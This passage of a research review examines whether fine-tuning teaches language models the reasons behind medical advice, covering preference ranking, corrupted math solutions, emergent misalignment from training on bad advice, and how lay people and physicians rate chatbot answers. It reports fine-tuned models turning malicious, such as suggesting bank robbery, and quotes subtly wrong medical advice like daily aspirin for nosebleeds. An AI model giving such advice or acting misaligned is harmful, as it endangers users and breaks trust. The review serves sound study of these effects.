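Neither kind of fine-tuning changed any of these scores by as much as one point, which is well within the uncertainty of a sample this size. How the answers were scored made a much larger difference. On the Reddit pairs, Llama 2's ranking by total log-probability agreed with the votes only 24% of the time, well below chance. This is probably because people often preferred the longer answer, which total log-probability penalizes.

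In an extreme case, a user chatting about VPN services said they would check a review site, and raters preferred a long paragraph of further tips to the reply "You're welcome." A 2.8-billion-parameter model gave the short reply a log-probability about 458 units higher than the paragraph's, but that gap is almost no evidence of what the model knows about VPNs.

Tülu 2's demonstrations weren't chosen to match these datasets, so the table isn't a direct test of imitating the preferred answers. Chen and colleagues also ran that test, fine-tuning several pretrained models on the preferred answers, and found no significant rise in ranking accuracy. They say this isn't surprising, because the model receives no information about the relative quality of the preferred and rejected answers.

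That explanation is slightly too strong, because the winners alone contain some information about quality. If winners and losers come from the same source, answers that people like appear more often among the winners. Zhang and Ranganath's theory of training on winners shows that this information is small. A model that fits the winners perfectly multiplies the probability of each answer by twice its chance of beating a random answer from the original model. In the earlier example of answers A and B, those chances were 0.38 and 0.68, so B's log-probability rises relative to A's by $\log(0.68/0.38) = 0.58$.

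A shift of 0.58 was enough to put B first because A started only slightly ahead. But for the kidney patient, the ibuprofen answer led the careful answer by 8 units. To overturn that lead in one round, the careful answer would have to be about 3,000 times as likely to win as the ibuprofen answer. Full answers often differ by many units because of length and wording alone, so training on winners could teach a model something about quality and still leave nearly every ranking unchanged.

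This null result also has limited bearing on expert advice, because the "preferred" answer in the assistant dataset was whichever of two model-written answers a crowd worker chose, and it may have contained no reasoning worth learning. A supporter of the substance view could fairly say that these models had no rich demonstrations to learn from.

### Low scores after training on comparisons

Models trained on human comparisons did no better. Most of those that Chen and colleagues tested ranked fewer than 60% of pairs correctly on the common datasets, though the synthetic pairs were the main exception. A low score therefore can't by itself show that imitation is the problem, since models that also trained on worse answers scored low too.

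Part of the reason is that RLHF and DPO keep the new model close to the one it started from. Chen and colleagues give a formula for a model that optimizes either objective perfectly on a pair:

$$\frac{\pi^*(y_w \mid x)}{\pi^*(y_l \mid x)} = \frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_w \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_l \mid x)} \left(\frac{\alpha}{1-\alpha}\right)^{1/\beta}$$

Here $\pi^*$ is the ideal tuned model, $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is the starting model, $\alpha$ is the share of raters who prefer $y_w$, and $\beta$ sets how strongly training keeps the tuned model close to $\pi_{\text{ref}}$. The formula relies on the standard assumption that the gap between two answers' hidden quality scores determines how often raters prefer each one.

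Suppose 80% of raters prefer the careful answer for the kidney patient, but the starting model makes the ibuprofen answer $e^8$, or about 2,980, times more probable. With $\beta = 0.1$, the raters' odds of 4 to 1 become a factor of $4^{10}$, or about 1.05 million, so the ideal model makes the careful answer about 350 times more probable than the ibuprofen answer. With $\beta = 1$, the factor is only 4, and the ibuprofen answer remains about 745 times more probable, so the model ranks the pair wrongly even though it fits its objective exactly.

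Chen and colleagues applied the formula to a dataset in which several people had voted on each pair. Since they didn't know $\beta$ for every model, they tried values from 0.01 to 10. The four tuned models ranked 53% or 54% of pairs correctly by average log-probability, while the median score for an ideal model was between 73% and 98%. The tuned models ranked only 40% to 42% correctly by total log-probability, while the ideal median was between 93% and 99%. Chen and colleagues call the difference between the tuned and ideal scores the alignment gap, which ranged from 19 to 59 percentage points.

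The ideal score uses the raters' votes on the same pairs being ranked, so even a good model might not reach it on new questions. Part of the gap is therefore the ordinary difficulty of generalizing. But the models also fell short on pairs they had trained on. When Chen and colleagues trained three models with DPO, fewer than 10% of the wrongly ranked training pairs had switched to the right order by the time validation loss reached its lowest point. DPO mostly widened the margin on pairs the models already ranked correctly.

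They also derive how low the DPO loss on a pair must go before the order changes. If the starting model favours the worse answer by $c$ units, the loss must fall to $-\log \sigma(\beta c)$. For the kidney patient's pair, with $c = 8$ and $\beta = 0.1$, this is 0.37. Training in the earlier example reduced the loss only from 0.69 to 0.47, so it stopped before the order changed. By log-ratio, however, that partly trained model already favours the careful answer by 5 units. Whether it has learned the raters' preference depends on whether we judge it by what it will write or by how training changed it.

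Chen and colleagues don't recommend ranking accuracy as a measure of a model's overall quality. Early in DPO training, ranking accuracy and win rate (how often GPT-4 preferred the model's own answers) rose together. As the model moved further from its starting point, ranking accuracy kept rising but the win rate fell.

### Corrected translations

Preference pairs usually contain two separate answers that differ in many ways. Post-editing gives much closer pairs, because a professional translator corrects a machine translation and keeps most of its words. The corrected version should be better, since the translator made the changes to improve it. *Post-edits Are Preferences Too* (Berger, Exel and colleagues, 2024) uses such pairs to compare SFT with methods that also train on the uncorrected version.

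They trained a multilingual base model on 7,000 examples for English to German and 9,290 for English to Russian. They then checked how often the model gave the corrected version a higher average log-probability than the original, leaving out pairs that the translator hadn't changed. IPO, the comparison method in this table, is related to DPO and aims for a fixed gap between the two versions.

| Training | German, training pairs (%) | German, test pairs (%) | Russian, training pairs (%) | Russian, test pairs (%) |
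|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 55.1 | 57.8 | 51.9 | 59.5 |
| SFT on corrected versions | 57.9 | 61.7 | 49.6 | 57.2 |
| IPO on both versions | 65.2 | 68.3 | 57.3 | 62.3 |
| SFT, then IPO | 67.5 | 69.9 | 59.2 | 63.0 |

For German, SFT increased the model's preference for the better answer by 2.8 points on the training pairs and 3.9 points on the test pairs. Only the training gain was significant, because the test set was much smaller and each test-set figure had a margin of about 3 points either way. SFT may well have taught a small preference that carried over to new sentences. For Russian, the preference fell slightly on both sets, but not significantly.

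Training on both versions had a larger effect. IPO alone raised the German test score by more than 10 points, which supports the comparison view, but the model still ranked about three in ten pairs in the wrong order.

The log-probabilities show why SFT had so little effect on the ranking. Training on the corrected German translations made them more probable, but it also raised the probability of the uncorrected versions, which the model had never trained on. In Russian, the uncorrected versions gained more. Because the two versions share so much text, almost anything that makes one more probable also makes the other more probable. The same could happen with two medical answers that are identical except for the name of the drug.

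Meanwhile, SFT greatly improved the Russian model's translations. The base model often translated its instructions instead of the text. SFT raised its score on one automatic quality measure from 65.1 to 93.6. So a model can get much better at writing answers without getting better at ranking them.

### Newer models and datasets

Experiments from 2025 and 2026 mostly show the same pattern, although they use different scores and none tests expert medical answers. The closest experiment, in *Are Human-Aligned Models Models of Humans?* (Yuan, Lin and colleagues, 2026), fine-tuned a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model on three collections of human-written answers and scored new answers by log-ratio.

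All three fine-tuned models ranked a person's answer above the original Qwen model's in nearly every case. But when Yuan and colleagues used the same scores to predict which of two answers people preferred, agreement was weak. After they matched the answers for length, agreement fell to chance or below. This held for two datasets of model-written answers and one of human-written answers.

The fine-tuned models had learned to recognize human writing, but this barely helped them predict which answer people would like. This is close to what the form view predicts. However, the answers came from ordinary people, not experts, so they may not have been much better than the original model's. The original model had also already been instruction-trained, so the log-ratio partly measures how far fine-tuning undid a typical assistant's style. The result could be different with a plain base model and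 expert answers.

In a second experiment in the same work, Yuan and colleagues used ratings without explicit pairs. They trained models on several human answers to each question, giving more weight to answers with more votes. An answer scoring one standard deviation above the average could count about 7.4 times as much as an answer one standard deviation below it. This weighting improved the models' fit to preferences they hadn't trained on. Favouring unpopular answers made the fit worse, and shuffling the weights at random gave no improvement. The ordinary SFT loss can therefore teach preferences if people's judgements, which equal weighting ignores, determine how much each answer counts.

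Ranking answers by a model's own probabilities may miss some of what the model has learned. *Why is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?* (2025) compares this method with ranking by a small extra output layer that produces a score. With the same language model, data and loss, the probability-based rankings generalized worse because they relied more on superficial features of individual tokens. A model might therefore represent the difference between two answers internally while its log-probabilities mostly reflect their wording.

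*Artificial Hivemind* (2025) covers many more models but doesn't compare them before and after SFT. It compares human ratings with perplexity scores from 56 language models, scores from six reward models, which are built to predict preferences, and scores from four models asked to act as judges. The researchers collected 25 ratings for each of 15 answers to each of 50 open-ended prompts. All three kinds of score agreed noticeably less with people when answers were of similar quality, and also when the raters disagreed with one another. Some of the drop among similar answers is statistical, because correlations usually shrink when the ratings cover a narrower range. The drop still matters when one piece of advice is only subtly worse than another.

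Asking models for a verdict has worked better than using their probabilities, though the two methods were tested on different datasets. In *LFQA-HP-1M* (2026), a large collection of human preferences between long answers, GPT-4o picked the preferred answer 69% of the time, and Gemini 2.5 and Llama 4 each did so 68% of the time. Each model's choice was the majority of three verdicts. A logistic regression, a simple statistical model, also reached 68% using rubric scores for the answers. The language models may therefore have relied heavily on general qualities that a rubric can capture, and their accuracy doesn't show that they weighed the particular facts of each question. All three also received much more training than SFT alone, so we can't infer from their scores what imitation taught them.

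Imitation looks much more successful when experts judge a model's written answers. For *From Normative Frameworks to Alignment Data* (2026), Sencar, Beka and colleagues spent about a year building a dataset of answers grounded in Islamic ethics, theology and law. Seven specialists wrote, edited or approved about 2,800 answers, roughly a tenth of them on bioethics and medicine. The researchers added these to 2.9 million general training examples and trained a 4-billion-parameter model on the mixture. Three senior experts then compared its answers to 150 new questions with those of a model trained without the new data, without knowing which model wrote which. They preferred the first model's answers in 51.3% of their judgements and the second's in 14.4%.

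Adding 5,400 preference pairs from the same project made little further difference. The experts favoured the model with the extra pairs 28.0% of the time and the one without them 20.9% of the time, a gap that wasn't significant. The strong version of the comparison view predicts a larger gain. But the experts often disagreed about individual questions, which would make a small improvement hard to detect, and both models had also trained on a large set of general preference pairs.

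These results are consistent with the poor rankings, because a model only has to make some good answer likely for each question to write well. After SFT, it could reliably tell the kidney patient to avoid ibuprofen and still give a higher score to a smoothly written answer that recommends it.

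## What changes when the form of the answers is kept and the advice is made wrong

Developers could train one model on good medical answers and another on copies with the same length, layout and tone but wrong advice. If demonstrations taught only form, the two models would be the same. If they differ, training has passed on something besides form, though not necessarily the reasons for the advice, because wrong content can affect a model in other ways.

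Researchers have tried this with worked mathematics and everyday advice. In mathematics, a lot of wrong content did surprisingly little damage. But wrong advice changed how models behaved even on questions unrelated to the training data.

### Wrong numbers and shuffled steps

Li, Cao and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Can Easily Learn to Reason from Demonstrations*, fine-tuned a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model on 4,618 long solutions to mathematics problems. Another model had written the solutions, which included second thoughts and abandoned attempts but all reached the right answer. The researchers then damaged the solutions and trained a fresh copy of the model on each damaged version. Some changes affected the content of the steps, for example by replacing digits with random ones. Others shuffled whole steps, deleted them or replaced them with steps from other problems.

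| Training solutions | Average accuracy on four benchmarks (%) |
|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 54.2 |
| Correct | 66.3 |
| Wrong final answers | 63.1 |
| 70% of digits random | 62.0 |
| All digits random | 2.7 |
| All words such as "wait" and "but" removed | 63.0 |
| All steps shuffled | 56.1 |
| All steps deleted, final write-up kept | 49.5 |
| All steps replaced with steps from other problems | 44.5 |

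(Li and colleagues list 56.7 as the starting model's average, but its four scores average 54.2.)

Training on wrong final answers still gave the model about three quarters of the gain. Most of the shortfall came from one 30-problem competition, where accuracy fell from 40% to 30%, a difference of three problems, so the shortfall may be partly chance. Shuffling the steps removed nearly all the gain, and replacing them left the model worse than before training.

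Li and colleagues conclude that the structure of the reasoning is critical and that the content of individual steps has little effect. By "structure" they mean that each step follows from earlier ones, which is more than appearance, so the conclusion supports the form view less than it first seems to. The appearance of careful reasoning was neither sufficient nor necessary for good performance. The model trained on shuffled steps kept that appearance. It wrote long answers and used words like "wait" more often than the model trained on correct solutions. Over 92% of its responses opened with a word such as "Alternatively", before there was anything to reconsider. Removing those words from the training data lowered the score by only 3.3 points.

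The collapse to 2.7% also shows that content can matter a great deal. A calculation suggests why it was so sudden. When 70% of digits are random, the correct digit still appears 37% of the time (30% unchanged, plus a tenth of the other 70%), and each wrong digit appears 7% of the time. A model that imitated these frequencies exactly would still give the correct digit the highest probability. When all the digits are random, each one appears 10% of the time, so the solutions no longer favor the correct one. Imitation can still work with many errors in the data if they are scattered and the right answer remains the most common one.

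Experiments on computer code gave a similar result. *On Code-Induced Reasoning in LLMs* reports 3,331 experiments in which damaging the structure of training code generally hurt models more than damaging its meaning, especially on math and coding tasks. Models trained on corrupted code with misleading signals remained competitive as long as the code kept its surface regularities.

Li and colleagues claimed in the title of their preprint that structure, not content, is what matters. They dropped that phrase from the published version, *Language Models Can Easily Learn to Reason from Demonstrations* (2025). In the abstract they still call structure critical, but instead of claiming that content has minimal impact, they report that training on incorrect content still brings significant gains. This describes the results better. They measured only whether the models could solve problems, so their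 experiment can't show whether training on wrong content changed the models in other ways.

### Wrong advice in a competent voice

In 2025, Betley and colleagues found that training GPT-4o to write insecure code also made it give malicious answers to unrelated questions, which they named emergent misalignment. Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI then tested whether bad advice had the same effect (*Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, 2025). They had GPT-4o write 6,000 questions in each of eight subjects, including health, law, car maintenance and mathematics. It wrote three answers to every question, one correct, one obviously wrong and one subtly wrong. They fine-tuned separate copies of GPT-4o on each set.

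In one example from the health data, a user has frequent nosebleeds after using the sauna. The correct answer suggests fluids, a saline spray, less heat and a visit to a health professional. The obviously wrong answer recommends more time in the sauna so the body gets used to it. The subtly wrong answer recommends a low dose of aspirin every day before the sauna, to "thin your blood and prevent vessels from bursting". This advice sounds informed, but thinner blood makes a nosebleed harder to stop.

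Wang and colleagues tested the models with 44 questions designed to bring out bad behaviour, most of them far from the training subject. They counted an answer as misaligned if it showed an intent to harm or control people, or promoted something illegal or unethical. When asked for ways to make money quickly, a model trained on wrong car advice suggested robbing a bank and starting a Ponzi scheme. Training on any of the sets of wrong answers produced clear misalignment, while training on correct answers in the same subjects produced none. In mixtures of right and wrong health answers, making a quarter of the answers subtly wrong was enough to cause mild misalignment.

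The same model wrote all three kinds of answer to the same questions, but the models trained on each kind behaved very differently. This refutes the claim that only form matters.

Training on subtly wrong answers caused slightly more misalignment than training on obviously wrong ones, although the subtle answers looked more like good advice. Part of this difference may come from the scoring, because Wang and colleagues discarded absurd or satirical replies and sampled again, and models trained on the obvious errors gave such replies more often. It is safer to conclude that bad advice still caused misalignment when it was competently written.

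The experiment doesn't cleanly separate form from content, though. In the nosebleed example, the correct answer is cautious and recommends seeing a professional, while both wrong answers are confident and dismiss the need for a doctor. A model might have learned the dismissive tone without learning what aspirin does. A stricter comparison would change the advice and keep the tone the same.

### Deleting, rewording and correcting bad answers

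Epifano (2026) came close to this in *Correct, Don't Delete*. He trained a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model on 6,849 bad medical answers mixed with an equal number of ordinary chat exchanges. He then repeated the training after changing a fixed random share of the bad answers. In some runs he deleted those answers, and in others he had a language model replace them with correct answers to the same questions. He instructed the language model to keep the format and tone, stay within 25% of the original length, and give real advice instead of just referring the patient elsewhere. In another condition, the language model reworded the bad answers but kept their claims.

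Without any changes, 28.5% of the trained model's coherent answers to 56 test questions were misaligned. The table gives the rates after each change, averaged over three training runs.

| Share of the bad answers changed | Deleted (%) | Reworded, bad advice kept (%) | Corrected (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 28.4 | 29.6 | 24.8 |
| 25% | 26.8 | not tested | 19.5 |
| 50% | 26.3 | not tested | 14.1 |

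Correcting a quarter of the bad answers reduced misalignment by about a third, while deleting the same answers made little difference. Correction also beat deletion at this share with a second base model and with bad financial advice. Rewording showed no sign of helping, but the evidence is thin because Epifano tested it only at 10%, with three runs, and the result is compatible with a fall of one point or a rise of three. A language model judged the reworded answers as bad as the originals, but nobody checked each claim, and a few answers had become more reckless.

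These rates fit a simple account in which the model learns how often medical answers are bad. Correcting half of the bad answers reduces their share of medical answers from 100% to 50%. If misalignment fell in proportion, it would drop from 28.5% to 14.3%, and Epifano measured 14.1%. For corrections of 10% and 25%, the same calculation gives 25.7% and 21.4%, fairly close to the measured rates. Deletion leaves all the remaining medical answers bad, so on this account it should have almost no effect on misalignment. Misalignment isn't always proportional to the share of bad answers, since Wang and colleagues found none in GPT-4o when only 5% of the health answers were wrong. But the account does explain why removing bad examples can reduce misalignment so much less than adding good ones.

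Correcting bad training answers also improved the model's medical advice. Epifano kept 200 medical questions out of training, and a language model scored each answer to them out of 100 by comparing it with a good reference answer. Correcting a quarter of the bad answers raised the average score by 17.3 points, while deleting them raised it by 4.5. The average was 26.1 points higher with half of the bad answers corrected than with half deleted.

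This is better evidence than the OpenAI comparison that the content of advice affects training, because the corrections were supposed to keep the tone and length. But it doesn't show what the model learned from the content. A model could become better at medicine by learning why particular advice harms particular patients, or by learning to answer as a careful person would and using medical knowledge it already had.

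### Scattered mistakes and a consistent kind of adviser

The mathematics and advice experiments seem to disagree partly because the researchers measured different things. Epifano found almost no damage when he tested his models on medical exam questions, much as one would test a mathematics model. On MedQA, a large set of such questions, none of the 17 fine-tuned models he checked differed from the original by more than 0.31 percentage points. But for written medical advice, the original model scored about 93, while the models trained on the unaltered bad data scored between 36 and 40. These models could still pick the right answer on an exam but no longer applied the same information when a patient asked for help. The kidney patient's case depends on this difference between facts and grounds.

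The mistakes also had different patterns. Random digits are wrong in every direction, and a model that tries to solve a problem and fails makes many kinds of error. The bad medical answers are wrong in much the same direction each time, because they play down danger and overstate what is safe. A consistent pattern like this is easy to learn, and it also gives evidence about who might be writing.

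Wang and colleagues propose an explanation along these lines. During pretraining, a model learns to continue text written by many kinds of people, including reckless and malicious ones. Training on bad advice lowers the loss by making the model answer more like those people. Those people also behave badly in other ways, so the model's answers to questions about money or power change too.

Suppose that in the earlier mixture of writers, 1 in 1,000 is reckless about everything, and 1 in 100,000 is reckless about medicine but careful about everything else. Both kinds would give the same bad medical answers, so however many of those answers the model trains on, the odds stay at 100 to 1 in favour of the writer who is reckless about everything. To get a model that is reckless only about medicine, developers would need to add examples of careful answers on other subjects, or restrict how far training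 can change the model. Epifano cites work by Soligo and colleagues, who found that a model learned to misbehave only in the narrow subject when they added a penalty for changing its behaviour elsewhere.

Wang and colleagues also found some direct evidence inside GPT-4o. They used a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks a network's internal activity into separate features, to compare the model's features before and after training on bad advice. One feature became more active after the training. In ordinary text, it was most active on quotations from morally questionable characters. When the researchers amplified this "toxic persona" feature in the original GPT-4o, the model gave misaligned answers. Suppressing it in the badly trained models reduced their misalignment.

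They then amplified the feature in the original model without training it. This lowered the loss on every set of wrong advice and raised it on almost every set of correct advice, so the SFT loss alone favors strengthening the feature. Models trained on obvious errors activated features for sarcasm and satire, while those trained on subtle errors activated a feature for understatement. Both patterns suggest that the models responded to what sort of person would give such an answer.

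### Tests of the speaker explanation

If a model mainly learns what kind of speaker it should sound like, training it on good answers about one subject should repair bad behaviour on others, even when those answers don't explain the original mistakes. Wang and colleagues took a GPT-4o that had been misaligned by training on insecure code and trained it for 35 steps on correct health advice, after which only 0.5% of its answers were still misaligned. The health advice repaired its coding less fully, and it remained more likely to write insecure code than a copy repaired with secure code.

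Epifano found a similar split in the opposite direction. He kept all the bad medical answers and added 1,712 careful answers about home repairs, bicycles, the outdoors and pets. Misalignment fell from 28.5% to 22.7%, about two thirds of the drop from correcting the medical answers, but the quality of medical advice did not clearly improve.

Another of his experiments suggests that bad training had left some of the models' medical knowledge unused. He took models already trained on the full set of bad answers and gave each a short second round of training. Training on corrections of the original medical answers reduced misalignment to 2.4%, and training on correct answers to other medical questions reduced it to 2.5%. General chat reduced it only to 14.9%, but raised the quality of medical advice by 38 points. General chat is unlikely to have taught that much medicine in 107 training steps.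 More probably, it moved the model back towards its usual way of answering, which made its existing knowledge available again.

Training on medical corrections still led to medical advice that scored 14.8 points higher than training on general chat did, so the speaker can't be the whole explanation. When Epifano mixed corrections into the original training, medical quality was also 6.6 points higher than with good answers to new medical questions. The model may also learn something about the particular mistakes, but these averages don't show whether that includes the reasons for the corrected advice.

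If the model is responding to the kind of person the answers seem to come from, honest mistakes should do less harm than reckless advice. Wang and colleagues tested this by training GPT-4o on people's real errors, including 5,039 low-quality human solutions to mathematics problems. Among models that remained coherent, fewer than 1% of answers were misaligned. Training on deliberately wrong mathematics answers that GPT-4o had written did cause misalignment, so wrong answers can cause it even when the subject is mathematics. The small effect of wrong solutions on Li and colleagues' models may therefore be partly because the errors came from sincere attempts.

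This comparison is flawed because the two sets differ in more than sincerity. People wrote one and a language model wrote the other. Training on the human answers also quickly made GPT-4o incoherent, so the researchers had to stop early. A cleaner test would use honest mistakes and equally wrong deliberate ones from the same writer.

### The same bad answers with an explanation

If bad advice changes a model by suggesting a reckless speaker, giving the model another explanation for the advice should weaken the effect. O'Brien, Young and colleagues tested this in *Inoculation Midtraining with Learned Neologisms* (2026), using a 120-billion-parameter base model. They first trained it on invented documents about a special research mode in which AI systems give harmful answers but behave well outside it. They then fine-tuned it on 18,447 risky answers about money, medicine and extreme sports,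 with a prompt saying that the model was in this mode. They left the prompt out at test time.

The model gave risky advice 21% of the time and misbehaved in 17% of tests on other matters. A second model, trained with the same prompts and answers but without the documents, had rates of 49% and 41%. Both models were trained with the unfamiliar prompt, so its presence alone can't explain the difference. Learning what the prompt meant changed what the first model learned from the answers. An ordinary prompt that described the assistant as deliberately harmful worked at least as well. The researchers removed that prompt for testing too.

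O'Brien and colleagues also rewrote the risky answers in German, capital letters, Shakespearean English and verse. The models carried these styles over to other questions even when the training made them much less likely to carry over the harmful advice. A model can therefore learn the style of an answer and treat its advice differently, which goes against any version of the form view in which models always carry over both together.

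The researchers paired every style only with risky advice, so we can't tell from the data whether a style makes bad advice more influential, or whether the model would learn the style equally well from good advice. The protection also didn't carry over reliably to models with 30 billion and 550 billion parameters, and prompts that resembled the training prompts brought back some of the misalignment.

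### Which bad answers have the most effect

Paulo, Jaburi and colleagues (2026), in *The Unequal Influence of Bad Advice*, found it only partly true that the most dangerous answers affect a model most. They used the OpenAI data on cars, careers and education, mainly with OLMo 3, a 7-billion-parameter model. They estimated from the model's gradients how much each bad answer contributed to misaligned behaviour, then removed some of the answers and trained again.

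When the model was trained on all 5,900 bad career answers, about 45% of its test answers were misaligned. Removing a random fifth of the data barely changed this rate. Removing the fifth with the highest estimated influence reduced it to about 40%, and removing the fifth with the lowest raised it to almost 55%. Removing the fifth that a separate classifier rated most harmful did not change it significantly. But when the researchers trained models on separate tenths of the data, sorted by the classifier's ratings, the more harmful tenths generally produced more misalignment. The differences were mostly smaller than when they sorted by estimated influence. Neither an answer's length nor the model's loss on it predicted its influence well.

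An answer can be dangerous without revealing much about the person giving it. A wrong dose could be a slip, but cheerfully calling doctors a waste of time suggests an attitude. The gap between how harmful an answer is and how much it influences the model fits the speaker explanation, but Paulo and colleagues didn't identify what the influential answers had in common. The most influential answers also differed between models, so whatever they share may depend on what a model learned before fine-tuning.

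The more harmful answers also mattered somewhat more in Epifano's medical data. Correcting the quarter of bad answers that a language model judged most harmful lowered misalignment by 3.5 points more than correcting a random quarter. In the financial data, choosing answers by harmfulness made no measurable difference. He also tried to use gradients to find the influential answers, which worked well on the groups of answers he used to develop the method but failed on new groups. However, correcting an answer is a different intervention from removing it, and the best answers to correct are not necessarily the ones that did the most damage.

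### Bad advice from a good speaker

A model might treat the aspirin answer as the work of a reckless adviser because the answer confidently dismisses doctors, or because aspirin makes bleeding harder to stop. Only the second reason would involve the medical grounds. Epifano looked inside his model for a direction that corresponded to reckless advice, and the one he found tracked confident, concrete instructions more than harm, which shows how easily tone can be mistaken for danger. The direction was also poor at picking out the bad answers, so it may not be what the model used in training.

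The kidney patient's case lacks most of these clues. The misleading answer is sympathetic, and a careful clinician might well give it to a different patient. A model that had learned only to answer like a careful clinician could give this answer and still pass every test of emergent misalignment.

Training data could separate the speaker from the reasons for the advice if every wrong answer were one that a good clinician would give to a different patient. For example, researchers could swap the answers given to patients with diseased kidneys and patients with healthy ones. The original and swapped sets would contain the same sentences, and so the same tone and the same facts about ibuprofen. If models trained on the two sets advised new patients differently, the difference would have to come from how each answer fitted the patient's question.

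*The Emperor's New Reasoning* found something similar in mathematics, where solutions matched to the wrong problems did far more damage than wrong final answers. But a solution to another problem is clearly off topic, while the exchanged medical answer would still be about back pain and ibuprofen. None of the experiments on bad advice used exchanged answers that stay on topic, so they don't show whether a model would detect the mismatch.

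## Whether human ratings track the grounds of medical advice

To test whether a model detects advice that doesn't fit the patient, researchers need raters who can detect it too. If raters judge medical advice by its tone, a model that has learned only tone will seem to do better than one that has learned the grounds for the advice. Gudibande and colleagues suspected that crowd workers overlooked errors in confident imitations of ChatGPT. Studies of medical answers show more clearly what lay people miss and what physicians notice.

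### What lay raters notice

*People over trust AI-generated medical responses* (Shekar, Pataranutaporn and colleagues, 2024) tested how lay people rate accurate and inaccurate medical advice. NEJM AI published it in 2025 as *People Overtrust AI-Generated Medical Advice despite Low Accuracy*. The researchers took 150 questions from HealthTap, a website where registered doctors answer patients, and had GPT-3 answer them too. Four physicians then judged whether each AI answer was accurate, answering "yes", "maybe" or "no". An answer counted as accurate if no physician said "no" and at most two said "maybe", and 56% of the answers met this standard.

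The 300 participants, in three groups of 100, each saw ten questions with one answer apiece. The answers came from a pool of 30 accurate AI answers, 30 inaccurate ones and 30 by doctors. The first group tried to guess whether a doctor or an AI had written each answer and was right about half the time. The second group rated the answers without knowing the source. These are the averages for the 96 people who passed the screening:

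| Source of the answer | Called valid (%) | Trustworthy (1–5) | Complete and satisfactory (1–5) | Would follow the advice (1–5) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI, accurate | 95 | 4.26 | 4.03 | 4.00 |
| AI, inaccurate | 87 | 4.06 | 3.77 | 3.85 |
| Doctor | 81 | 3.85 | 3.55 | 3.68 |

The accurate AI answers scored significantly higher than the doctors' answers on the first three measures. The inaccurate ones also averaged higher, but those differences weren't significant.

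Comparing the accurate and inaccurate AI answers is a better test of whether ratings track medical grounds, because the same model wrote both. Participants favored the accurate answers, but only slightly. If we rank answers by whether a participant called them valid, with half credit for ties, a random accurate AI answer beats a random inaccurate one 54% of the time. The figure for trust ratings is about 56%, if we treat them as normally distributed. A model could match ratings like these quite well without using any medical knowledge.

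Part of the AI's lead over the doctors probably came from clearer writing. Participants found both kinds of AI answer easier to understand, and some of the doctors' answers were hard to read. One, which explained how to tape an athlete's fingers, was full of typing errors and unclosed brackets.

The study may make lay raters look worse than they are, though. An answer with one "yes" and three "maybes" counted as inaccurate, so some of the inaccurate answers were only doubtful. The physicians who assigned these labels also seem to have known that they were reading AI answers. When three of them also rated the doctors' answers, they scored the AI significantly lower for accuracy, strength and completeness. Six other physicians, who didn't know the sources, found no significant difference. Because these were different people, knowing the source may not fully explain why the two groups' ratings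 differed, but some answers labelled inaccurate may have been fine. Participants also only imagined being the patient, and GPT-3 is now a very old model.

Source labels affected lay people too. Shekar and colleagues told each member of the third group that the answers came from a doctor, an AI, or a doctor with AI help, regardless of who wrote them. Accurate AI answers earned more trust under the "doctor" label. Inaccurate ones didn't, so participants may have detected inaccuracy better than the small gaps in the table suggest. Either way, raters shouldn't know who wrote an answer.

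### What physicians mark down

Physicians can see problems in well-written answers that most patients miss. For *Large language models provide unsafe answers to patient-posed medical questions*, Draelos, Afreen and colleagues (2025) collected 888 answers, nearly all in late 2024, by typing 222 common questions into four public chatbots. The questions were short, such as "How do I get rid of my headache?", and the researchers added no instructions.

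Fifteen physicians rated answers to questions matched to their specialties. For each question, one physician rated all four chatbots' answers, in random order and without knowing which chatbot wrote which answer. The physicians labeled an answer "acceptable" if it was as good as one a board-certified specialist would write, and "problematic" otherwise. They also tagged each problem and gave every answer a score from 1 to 5.

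They found 21.6% of Claude 3.5 Sonnet's answers problematic, 27.5% of Gemini 1.5 Flash's, 31.5% of GPT-4o's and 43.2% of Llama's. They tagged an answer as unsafe if acting on any part of it could harm the patient, and they gave that tag to 5.0% of Claude's answers and about 13% of GPT-4o's and of Llama's. All four chatbots now have successors, so these rates are weak evidence about current ones.

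The tags are more useful here than the rates. The most common problem was failing to ask for information that the advice depended on, and the rarest was poor writing. For example, when someone wanted to lower their blood pressure quickly, Gemini told them to eat more potassium-rich food. The physician objected that people with chronic kidney disease clear potassium poorly, and that too much of it can stop the heart. GPT-4o suggested water or diluted juice for a constipated baby, but infants under six months shouldn't have water. Both answers leave out a dangerous exception, as the ibuprofen answer did.

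The kidney patient states the diagnosis, whereas these questions contained almost no facts about the patient. A chatbot could do well only by asking for those facts or listing the exceptions. The ratings therefore show whether a chatbot covers exceptions, but not whether it would use a fact the patient had already given.

The average scores also hid much of this. More than a fifth of Claude's answers fell below a specialist's standard, but its average score was still 4.02 out of 5.

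Only one physician rated the answers to each question, so Draelos and colleagues couldn't measure agreement between physicians. The comparison between chatbots is still fair, since the same physician rated all four chatbots' answers to each question. But other physicians might have found higher or lower rates of problematic answers. No one rated doctors' answers to the same questions, so we don't know how many of those would have been problematic.

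### Putting the reasons in a rubric

Physicians can also write down what a good answer needs before anyone sees the model's answer, as they did for OpenAI's HealthBench (2025). According to *ClinConsensus* (2026), which compares HealthBench with a newer Chinese benchmark, 262 physicians wrote 48,562 criteria for 5,000 conversations, with a median of 11 per conversation. Fierce Healthcare's *OpenAI pushes further into healthcare with release of HealthBench* adds that these physicians had practised in 60 countries, and that some conversations were generated synthetically while others came from people trying to expose the models' weaknesses.

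When physicians write a criterion for one case, they come close to stating the grounds for good advice in that case. For the kidney patient, they might require an answer to advise against ibuprofen unless a doctor agrees, and to give the kidney disease as the reason. A grader who checks these two points can't give credit for a sympathetic tone.

Adding up scores across criteria can hide the problem again. *ClinConsensus* describes HealthBench's scoring as compensatory, meaning that an answer can make up for missing one criterion by meeting others. Suppose the kidney patient's rubric has 11 equally weighted criteria, ten of them about things like dose, duration, warning signs and clarity. The ibuprofen answer could miss only the criterion about kidneys and still score 91%. *ClinConsensus* scores its own cases by whether an answer meets the required criteria together, so strengths elsewhere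 can't cancel out a serious omission. Giving the decisive criteria more weight would also help.

Averaging over conversations causes the same problem. *Reasoning LLMs in the Medical Domain* (2025), a survey, reports that the best models' average HealthBench scores had doubled within a year. But their worst-case performance was about a third lower, and they were still unreliable in emergencies and at seeking missing context.

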